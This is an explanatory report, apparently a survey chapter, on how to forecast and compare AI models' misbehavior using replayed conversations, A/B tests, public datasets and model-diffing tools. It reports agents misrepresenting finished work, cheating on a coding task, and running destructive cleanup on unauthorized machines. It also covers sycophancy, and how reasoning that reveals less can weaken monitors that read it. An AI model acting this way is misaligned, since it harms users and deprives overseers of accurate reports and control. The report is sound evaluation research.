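Williams and colleagues audited real GPT-5.4 conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehavior, as they had predicted. The prediction covered anything that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behavior at that rate would produce about 20 cases in a sample of 700,000, with about a half-percent chance of fewer than 10. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behavior that appears at least 10 times. They did not measure whether it does.

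The forecast for calculator hacking itself was badly wrong. GPT-5.2 had done it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's and about 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, and they concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. The error affects attribution as well as forecasting, because a company that had only the replay would have credited GPT-5.4 with almost eliminating the behavior.

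OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of Sol, the flagship version, showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI had changed the pipeline considerably by then, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this result is weak evidence that the behavior has gone.

### Dividing a change between the model and everything else

Replay avoids several problems that weaken comparisons within logs. Both models reply to the same conversation prefixes, so nobody has to label what each user wanted, and a difference between the models can't come from a change in the mix of requests or from people choosing a model to suit their task.

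The rates of hateful content show how this division works. The real rate was 17.9 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4, a rise of about 21. When GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 25.1. By this estimate, the new model accounts for about 7 of those 21. The other 14 come from changes in what people asked, differences between the simulation and the product, or both, and we can't tell which from these three rates.

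One problem is that the 17.9 comes from the real product and the 25.1 from the simulation. If the simulation makes every model look slightly better or worse than it is, the estimate of the model's share includes that bias. Comparing two simulations avoids this, provided that the bias affects both models equally. GPT-5.2's simulated rate for hateful content was 14.3, so this comparison raises the new model's share from 7 points to about 11.

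This probably explains much of the contrast in the results. Williams and colleagues judged direction by comparing two simulated rates, so a constant bias would have cancelled out. In the failed test they compared a simulated rate with the real one, so the full bias affected the result. Attribution depends on the comparison between simulations, so the method may be better suited to determining which of two models misbehaves more than to estimating how often either one does. But the calculator-hacking error shows that the bias isn't always constant.

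OpenAI has since moved towards this kind of comparison. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), it called its pipeline "still experimental" and warned of biases that were sometimes significant. By July it was replaying GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations with both GPT-5.5 and Sol and reporting the difference, which it said removes confounding effects of the pipeline. On average, Sol produced about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. Sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and harmful replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Sol also misrepresented finished work about 30% less often.

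OpenAI treated a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and didn't correct for the number of categories it tested. Up to one category in ten would pass that test even if the two models were identical, so the small differences are best treated as leads to check after release. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts this way because the pipeline had changed too much by then.

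The same design works for coding agents, with another language model simulating the tools. OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and a pre-final version of Sol continue its employees' coding sessions from the same points. Some of the sessions were originally with GPT-5.5 and others with Sol, so neither model had the advantage of always continuing its own work. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior. Its second-highest level covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

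Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates stayed low. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. This agreement is useful because the two measurements have different weaknesses. The simulation used imitation tools, while in real use employees could have given the new model different work. In one real case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When Sol couldn't find the names, it ran destructive cleanup on three other machines without asking.

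The result of a replay depends on which model is used for comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. But Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5, so some of Astra's improvement may only reverse that earlier increase in misbehavior. Replaying the same tasks with GPT-5.5 as well would show how much.

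## What can make a replay misleading?

OpenAI's replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would almost stop calculator hacking, but after release the model did it three times as often as GPT-5.2. People may have brought GPT-5.4 different conversations, or the test setup may have differed from the real product. After the release, Williams and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by replaying GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations.

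### The setup and the traffic

The second replay gave them three rates for each kind of misbehavior, all for replies that GPT-5.4 wrote.

| Rate | Source of the conversations | Where GPT-5.4 replied |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate | GPT-5.4's users | ChatGPT |
| Own-traffic replay | GPT-5.4's users | Simulation |
| Forecast | GPT-5.2's users | Simulation |

The real rate and the own-traffic replay differ only in the setup. The own-traffic replay and the forecast differ only in the conversations. The two errors multiply to give the total:

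real rate / forecast = (real rate / own-traffic replay) × (own-traffic replay / forecast)

Errors from the replay setup and from using old conversations can also partly cancel out. In an invented example, the real rate of an unwanted behavior is 30 per 100,000 replies, a replay of the model's own traffic gives 10, and the forecast from old conversations was 20. The setup cut the measured rate to a third of the real one, and the old conversations then doubled it. The forecast is off by a factor of only 1.5, so the two larger errors are easy to miss.

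The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from the setup. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect setup, the worst forecast among the 20 categories would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the setup must account for a factor of at least 8. This implies that even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the simulation could have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with 35 in the real product.

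The 2.5 figure reflects more than a change in what people asked for, because the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations also contain each model's own earlier replies and users' reactions to them. The combined difference was still modest, which is good evidence for the method. But the two models came out within a few months of each other and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the difference would stay modest after a large change in what a model can do, because people would then bring it new tasks.

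Replaying more recent conversations should reduce the traffic error. The researchers drew GPT-5.2's conversations from 11 December to 31 January, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better, because rates had varied so much within single releases. Forecasts made by replaying WildChat, a much older public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

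Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the setup error came from generating the replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. A company can also check for setup errors before a release by replaying the current model on that model's own traffic and comparing the replayed rate with the real one. For GPT-5.2, the two rates agreed within a factor of about 1.5 for the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures. The replay underestimated harassment, giving 37.6 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 56.0.

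Using this gap to correct the forecasts helps a little but can't replace a faithful setup. Scaling up the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Applied to all nine categories, the correction moves four forecasts clearly closer to the real rate and two clearly further away.

A faithful replay also has to include whatever the product adds to the conversation, such as memory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that a stored user profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models it tested, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Omitting the profile would barely change the results for the least affected model but would badly understate the sycophancy of the most affected one.

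A model might also behave better if it noticed that it was in a simulation, but this seems to be a small problem so far. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 62% in tests designed to provoke scheming. However, the monitor used to measure this can only detect what the model writes in its reasoning.

### Tools that have moved on

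Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and services that change. Suppose an agent worked on fixing a program in March. By April, colleagues have rewritten half of the code, and a server that was refusing connections works again. A new model given the same user message in April faces a different task. A session can include hundreds of actions on these files and services, so rebuilding its environment exactly may be impossible. Running an unreleased model on live systems is riskier than an inexact replay, because the model could leak data or destroy files during the test.

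Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools by generating the output that each command would probably have produced. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 continued each session from a chosen point, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 then received the shared beginning of the session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, it would pick wrongly half of the time. With the first version, it picked wrongly in 11.6% of cases.

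The researchers gave the imitator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command returns an identical result and a server that failed in March fails again
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the imitator could run commands that need no outside service
- a searchable store of tool outputs from other sessions
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing

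Each aid that they tested seemed to help by itself. With all four, simulated endings passed as real 49.5% of the time.

That figure is encouraging but easy to overrate. The judge and the imitator were the same model, so they may share blind spots, although the researchers tuned both sets of instructions over eight rounds. The figure is also an average over ordinary sessions, and the rare sessions in which an agent does something destructive may be the hardest to imitate. The sample covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The original session also helps least when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is when comparing them matters most.

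A stronger check compares simulated and real rates of misbehavior. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own coding sessions matched its real ones just about within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Because GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates were close, that difference probably reflects the models.

### Another model's words

Unless the chosen message opens the conversation, the prefix contains the old model's replies, presented as if the new model had written them. If the old model told the wife in the earlier examples that her husband was selfish, the new model must either agree or contradict what looks like its own opinion. Choosing messages at random makes this common, because a conversation with twenty user messages is twenty times as likely to be picked as a conversation with one.

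*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping a question fixed and varying what came before it. From a set of 200 questions, the experiment used only those that Meta's Llama 3.1 had answered at least once with the behavior under study and at least once without it. The model tended to repeat whatever it had done earlier in the conversation. This tendency was fairly strong for refusals and sycophancy but weak for made-up facts, so a replay is probably more trustworthy for some behaviors than for others.

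The length of a prefix seems to matter less than its content. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation lowered sycophancy by about 1.5 points on average. Compared with technical conversation, conversation that revealed the user's character raised sycophancy in 13 of the 14 models, by up to 10.5 points. The experiment tested only one length.

Companies sometimes use inherited turns on purpose. In a technique called prefilling, testers give a model part of an existing conversation, which it reads as its own, and ask it to continue. Anthropic has used prefilling to test how Claude responds to users who mention suicide or self-harm, starting from real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly.

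| Appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Scenarios over several turns | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 91% | 73% | 36% |

Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three, is within 1.5 points of the others on single messages but 55 points behind Opus 4.5 when it has to continue a conversation that may have gone wrong. Each row uses different material, so the numbers don't show exactly how much the inherited turns lower the scores, but they do show that the gap between two models depends heavily on where the test starts. Anthropic points out that the last row measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes, which a model that wouldn't have made those mistakes may never need to do.

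The contrast is even sharper in the sycophancy tests from the same Anthropic post. In one test, a Claude model played the user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the conversation. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. In the other, the models continued a broad set of older conversations, and Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. If some of those conversations contained nothing to correct, these percentages understate the models' ability to correct course.

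Anthropic attributes Haiku's lead to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A model that rarely starts flattering users may thus still go along with flattery already in the transcript, and the two tests measure different behaviors.

A replay keeps the old model's earlier replies, so a poor old model can make its successor look worse than it will be in real use. A careful old model's replies may also lead a careless successor to behave better in the replay than it will after release, when it writes the early replies itself. One remedy is to report results on opening messages separately, since no model replies precede them. Another is to replay both models on both models' conversations and check whether the same model does better each time.

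### Choosing conversations that went wrong

Prefilled tests often use conversations in which an older model behaved badly, because such cases are rare in a random sample. This saves a lot of work but distorts comparisons.

Suppose a model flatters users in 25% of its replies, and the risk is the same in every conversation. Researchers take 1,000 conversations and keep the 250 in which it flattered, so its recorded rate in this selection is 100%. If they run the same model again on those 250 prefixes, it will flatter in about 63 of them, or 25%, because each new reply is a new random draw. If they compared the new replies with the recorded ones, they would wrongly conclude that flattery had fallen by three-quarters, although the model hasn't changed.

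Real conversations differ in how much flattery they invite, so the rerun usually falls somewhere between 25% and 100%. If each conversation has its own risk,

rerun rate = average risk + (variance of the risk / average risk)

For example, if a quarter of the conversations have a risk of 85% and the rest have a risk of 5%, the average is still 25%, but the variance is 0.12 and the rerun rate is 0.25 + 0.12/0.25 = 73%. The drop from 100% to 73% still doesn't reflect a change in the model, and the only way to know its size is to rerun the old model.

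Rerunning the old model doesn't remove all the bias, because the test conversations were still selected for its failures. Suppose the old model always flatters people who write about their partners, the new one always flatters people who write about their business plans, and neither flatters anyone else. If each topic makes up a quarter of the traffic, both models flatter users in 25% of conversations. But a test built from the old model's failures contains only conversations about partners, so the old model fails all of them again when rerun, and the new model passes them all.

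Anthropic used this kind of selection in its study of personal guidance. For training, the researchers wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude generated two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's principles for Claude's behavior.

Anthropic tested the new models on real guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Each model continued the conversations, and a grader labeled its new reply. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found lower rates across all areas of guidance, and for Claude Mythos Preview.

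The published description implies that Opus 4.6 also wrote new replies for this test. If so, the test avoids the simplest error, which would be to compare Opus 4.7's new replies with recorded failures. But Anthropic's post doesn't say which earlier models wrote the selected conversations. If many came from Opus 4.6 rather than older models, the comparison is less fair, because the test concentrates on Opus 4.6's weak spots and makes Opus 4.7 look better than it should.

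Two examples in the post compare a new reply with an old failure. In one, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The comparison shows what better behavior looks like, but not how often either model produces it.

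The stress test can't show why Opus 4.7 does better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between model generations, and isolating the effect of the new training data would take a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without that data. The gain may also be largest on conversations like those in the test, since both the training scenarios and the test came from studying situations in which Claude had been sycophantic. The improvement in areas other than relationships suggests that the gain is broader than that. The result is still fairly credible evidence that Opus 4.7 recovers from sycophantic conversations better than Opus 4.6 does, but it doesn't show that sycophancy halved in ordinary use.

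OpenAI's difficult prompts have the same weakness, which may partly explain why they predicted the direction of large changes only slightly better than chance. Researchers can avoid this by picking conversations by topic instead of outcome, or by using the failures of a model that isn't part of the comparison. When only the old model's failures are available, they should rerun the old model several times and say that the results apply only to those conversations.

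### One reply at a time

A replay has to stop after one reply, because the user's later messages responded to the original replies and the user isn't there to write new ones. If the new model asks the wife what her husband said when he came home, her next message in the log may be "You're right, he is selfish", which doesn't answer the question.

The missing reactions should matter most for behaviors that build up over a conversation. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 32.1. For replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, the prediction was 3.1 and the real rate was 5.2. Users' reactions to GPT-5.4 may have contributed to both errors. They can't explain all of the error for emotional dependence, because that prediction was too low by a factor of 3 and the change of conversations accounts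 for a factor of at most 2.5 in any category.

A replay can be extended by having another language model play the user for a few more turns, but this did not improve Williams and colleagues' estimates. One possible reason is that users' reactions matter little for most of their 20 categories, since many, such as inventing a tool's output, can occur in a single reply. Another is that simulated users don't react as people do. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests field studies in which people judge a model's replies inside their own chat windows, with their own history and memory. Such studies are realistic, but they are slow and expose real people to a model before anyone has measured its faults.

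### Graders that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders read a model's private reasoning when they look for dishonesty, and they count a reply as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the claim is false. If a new model makes just as many false claims but its reasoning reveals less about which ones are false, its measured fabrication rate will fall. Replaying the same conversations doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from how the replies are labeled.

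This could affect current comparisons. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. If the monitor in the simulated coding tasks relied on the reasoning, serious flags may have fallen from Sol to Astra partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Other alignment tests also favored Astra, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

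Williams and colleagues hid the model's reasoning from the grader in their WildChat replays to measure how much seeing it helps. The average forecast error for dishonest and similar behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Running every comparison with and without the reasoning would show whether a model's improvement depends on it. Actions such as deleting the wrong files leave evidence in the session regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning.

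### Behavior too rare to find

Even a perfect replay can reveal only behavior that occurs in the sample. Because of its sample size, Williams and colleagues' audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could reliably detect a new behavior only if it occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

On the assumption that ten cases were enough for the audit to notice a new behavior, they wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing anything. They allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of slipping through. If a behavior occurs in a share θ of N conversations, the condition is

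probability of fewer than 10 cases in N conversations ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For rare events this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, λ = N × θ:

probability of fewer than 10 cases ≈ e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

| Expected cases (λ) | Chance of fewer than 10 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

The condition holds when we expect about 20 or more cases, so the threshold is θ = 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%, which is about one conversation in 35,000. A behavior that occurs on average ten times per 700,000 conversations would go undetected nearly half of the time.

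The threshold rises if the audit recognizes a smaller share of cases than assumed. If it recognized only half of them and still needed ten, the behavior would have to be twice as common, at about 0.006%. The threshold also rises with smaller samples. The study had only about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to replay before GPT-5.4's release. With one reply to each, the same rule gives 20 / 200,000, or one in 10,000. A pre-release replay of that size could therefore miss new behavior more than three times as common as the threshold for the audit after release.

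A grader that looks for a known behavior can work with fewer cases, but its estimates become less reliable. At OpenAI's limit of about one message in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Some of the published forecasts were for behaviors nearly this rare. The forecast that extremist content would rise with GPT-5.4 was based on an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies, or roughly two flagged replies versus three in samples of about 200,000.

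If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a company with ten million conversations a day would see it about once a day.

Researchers could get further by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which Williams and colleagues propose for future versions. Suppose the disaster happens only in conversations about one subject, which make up 1% of traffic, and in one of every 100,000 of those. A random million conversations would include 10,000 on that subject and probably no disaster, while a million on that subject alone would yield about ten. Multiplying that rate by the subject's 1% share gives the correct overall rate of one in ten million. Unlike with a test built from past failures, researchers would know how much more often they picked each kind of conversation, so the correction would be exact.

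But the researchers have to know which subject is risky. The approach also fails when the danger comes from something the old model couldn't do. If GPT-5.2's users never asked it to manage a bank account, researchers can't learn from their conversations how GPT-5.4 would manage one.

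## How can models be compared when their users and tasks differ?

A replay needs a company's private conversations and working copies of both models. Analysts who lack either one usually compare how each model behaved with its own users. Often they compare the weeks before a release with the weeks after it and attribute any change to the new model.

### Before and after a release

Comparing models in ordinary use can overstate the effect of changing the model. In ordinary use, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues had both models answer the same GPT-5 conversations, the rate rose only from 12.2 to 20.2. The increase in ordinary use was more than three times the increase on the same conversations.

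Rates also change while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's weekly figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the median variation within one release was larger than the median change between consecutive releases. But Williams and colleagues found that above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from this sample, a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would produce one or two cases in a typical week. About a quarter of the weeks would have no cases and a sixth would have three or more, even if neither the users nor the model changed.

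Weekly variation also reflects changes to the system prompt, so it doesn't measure only how much users change. An analyst can still use it as a baseline for judging a release. If ordinary weeks often differ from each other as much as the weeks before and after a release do, the release isn't needed to explain the difference.

### Users who choose their model

If a company keeps its old model available after a release, an analyst can compare both models over the same weeks. This removes the effect of holidays and news events. But people who stay with the old model may differ from those who switch. People also choose a model to suit their work, as Anthropic's figures on programmers and tutors showed.

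A model's style can also influence who uses it. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyzed votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena and found that visitors tended to prefer humorous and emotionally expressive answers for writing prompts, but not for scientific and technical ones. People who mostly write may therefore move to a playful model, and programmers to a sober one. The two models' logs would then contain different requests partly because the models behave differently.

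Logs also leave out some users, such as people who don't let the company use their data. Two companies with different privacy settings would therefore log different groups of people, even if their users were alike.

### Assigning users at random

A company can prevent self-selection with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to the current model or the new one. Apart from chance variation, the two groups bring the same tasks and habits over the same weeks, so any further difference between them comes from the new model. The test also measures the whole policy effect, which a replay captures only in part.

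In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after running small A/B tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

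OpenAI's A/B tests had compared similar users but mostly measured their approval. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

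Approval is a poor test for flattery because people often like being flattered. OpenAI made this problem worse by adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the new version partly to earn the kind of approval that the tests measured. A good result therefore couldn't show whether the model had become more useful or more agreeable.

OpenAI could have used the same random groups to detect sycophancy by running a grader on their conversations. In an invented example, the old model is sycophantic in 9% of conversations and the new one in 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

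n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That is about 1,600 conversations per group, provided that each comes from a different user.

Detecting a change in rare behavior takes a far larger test. If a kind of misbehavior rises from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 replies, the formula gives about 785,000 per group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the two groups together would have needed about 0.3% of them. But the company would have had to expose 785,000 people to a model whose faults it didn't yet know. Replaying conversations avoids this, so it makes sense to do that before running an A/B test.

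Short tests can also miss effects that take time to develop. OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement reproduced on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). If someone enjoyed a chatbot's praise in the first week but found it hollow or came to depend on it after two months, a one-week test would record only the enjoyment.

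### Two answers to the same prompt

Researchers outside a company can't assign its users at random, but they can give the same prompt to models from several companies. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Since both models answer the same message, a difference between the answers can't come from the request. The votes are less useful for studying sycophancy, because they also reflect how much visitors like an answer, and visitors may like a sycophantic one.

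Dunlap and colleagues built VibeCheck to identify how the answers differ. They wanted to know why Meta's Llama-3-70B was about as popular on the site as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on standard tests of knowledge. GPT-4o read small batches of prompts with both answers and proposed scales on which the answers differed, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judged which answer in each pair was higher on each scale. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and its verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order.

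The separation score of a scale is

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ vᵢ

where n is the number of prompts and vᵢ is 1 if model A's answer to prompt i is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. If Llama's answer were friendlier on 50 prompts out of 100, less friendly on 20 and equal on 30, the score would be 0.30. VibeCheck drops scales with scores close to zero and scales on which the judges often disagree.

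Llama was funnier than its rivals, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. With VibeCheck's scales, a simple statistical model identified Llama's answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten generic scales that GPT-4o had written in advance, it reached 72%. But both sets of scales predicted visitors' votes only about 61% of the time, so the differences in style explained only a small part of what people preferred.

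VibeCheck is better at finding differences in style than errors of fact. When Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with those of people who had studied how GPT-3.5's answers differed from human ones, VibeCheck had found most of the same differences but missed GPT-3.5's tendency to make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs can produce different scales.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) criticizes VibeCheck for not controlling the contexts in which it compares models. The criticism is only partly fair, since both models answer the same prompts in VibeCheck. But a single batch may contain a poem, a programming error and a medical question, so a difference that appears only in medical answers could easily go unnoticed.

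Their own tool groups similar prompts before either model answers, so the answers can't influence the clusters. Both models then answer every prompt in a cluster. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ on that kind of request. Another model scores fresh answers on how well they fit the hypothesis, without any information about which model wrote them. The tool keeps the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models better than chance would. It also corrects for the number of hypotheses, since testing 135 false ones at the 5% level would let about seven through.

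To test the tool, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a Google model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona and left the other copy unchanged. They tested 36 personas, four times each. In every run, the tool identified the persona from at least one cluster of prompts about something else, and on average it did so from 65% of those clusters.

Differences between real models were harder to see. The researchers compared a version of Llama with a copy trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On their largest set of clusters, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed. For a random pair of answers, one from each model, the scores would rank the two correctly 74% of the time within the cluster that produced the hypothesis and 69% of the time in other clusters. The 69% figure is useful evidence about dispositions because it shows how far a difference extends beyond the requests in which the tool found it.

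*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the same 1,000 real users' prompts from WildChat. The newer version used more tables, and a text search confirmed this, finding them in 13.9% of its answers and 0.7% of the older version's. In a before-and-after comparison of logs, such a rise might have come from more office workers using the service. Here both versions answered the same prompts, so the rise came from the model.

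This method finds only differences that the chosen prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Their tool failed to find this, and so did a rival tool based on the internal features of a separate model. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and none of the model's answers stated it. Another model, trained to give risky financial advice, was easier to detect, but its harmful advice set it apart on only 3.4% of the prompts.

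An automated agent that chooses its own prompts could look for such behavior more actively, and *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* discusses this approach. But rates measured on prompts chosen to expose a fault are a poor guide to how often users will see it.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

A random sample of WildChat avoids that problem. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use it to estimate how often current models misbehave. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 random WildChat conversations, and the researchers compared the results with OpenAI's private records. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic.

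WildChat also predicted which of two models would do better. It was right only 63.9% of the time, though that is clearly better than guessing.

Part of the error may be due to chance. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the other in 12. Samples of 100,000 replies would rank them correctly only about two-thirds of the time, even if WildChat represented current users perfectly. Larger samples would reduce this error but not the error from using old conversations.

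The test checks replays against real rates, which reflect both the model and its users. A comparison of models needs only the model's part. If two models behave alike but one has riskier users, replaying the same conversations through both will correctly show no difference, and the test will count this as a mistake. This probably matters little for consecutive ChatGPT models but would matter more for models with very different users. The 63.9% therefore measures how well WildChat forecasts real rates, and WildChat's accuracy at isolating the model's part may be higher.

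In a fuller account, Sheahan and Carroll added OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For each kind of misbehavior, they ranked the five models by the rate estimated from WildChat and by the real rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. About 95% of the estimated rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. The estimates are precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

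The estimates were least accurate for behavior related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results or falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains few conversations involving tools or longer tasks. About two-thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only sent a greeting.

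Nobody has published a similar check against private records for other companies' models. WildChat's original answers came from OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dataset is especially good at predicting how OpenAI's models behave. Other companies could settle this by replaying WildChat with their own models and publishing the error against their own records, without releasing any private conversations.

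Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had GPT-5.4 decide whether each answer contained any misaligned behavior, without giving it a list of categories. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. The two rankings have 11 models in common and order 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way.

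The agreement between the two rankings is encouraging, but its meaning is unclear. Anthropic designed Petri to look for serious dangers such as deception and attempts to escape oversight, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. If so, a model could rank well in both and still have a rare, dangerous tendency.

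An OpenAI grader may also favor OpenAI's models, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". When they repeated the grading with o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against a strong bias, because a competitor built Petri. Repeating the grading with models from several companies would be a simple further test.

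### Comparing agents by their actions

Agents are harder to compare in this way because a single task can involve hundreds of actions, and two agents may do them in a different order. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares individual actions instead. The tool looks for types of action that are common in one group of runs and rare in others, then shows them to a human reviewer.

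The reviewer doesn't have to know in advance what to look for, but graders often do. In one example, an agent had copied the answer to a coding problem from a place where it shouldn't have looked. Claude Opus 4.6 called the action routine, and recognized the cheating only after Zhong and colleagues described this kind of behavior.

Hodoscope has a language model summarize each action in two short lines that say what the agent did and why. The summary omits the names of files, programs and functions. Otherwise, actions would cluster by project, and two agents doing the same thing in different programs would look unrelated. As in Clio, another model turns each summary into an embedding. The tool then arranges the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

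For each group of runs g, Hodoscope estimates a density f_g(p), which measures how concentrated the group's actions are around point p on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

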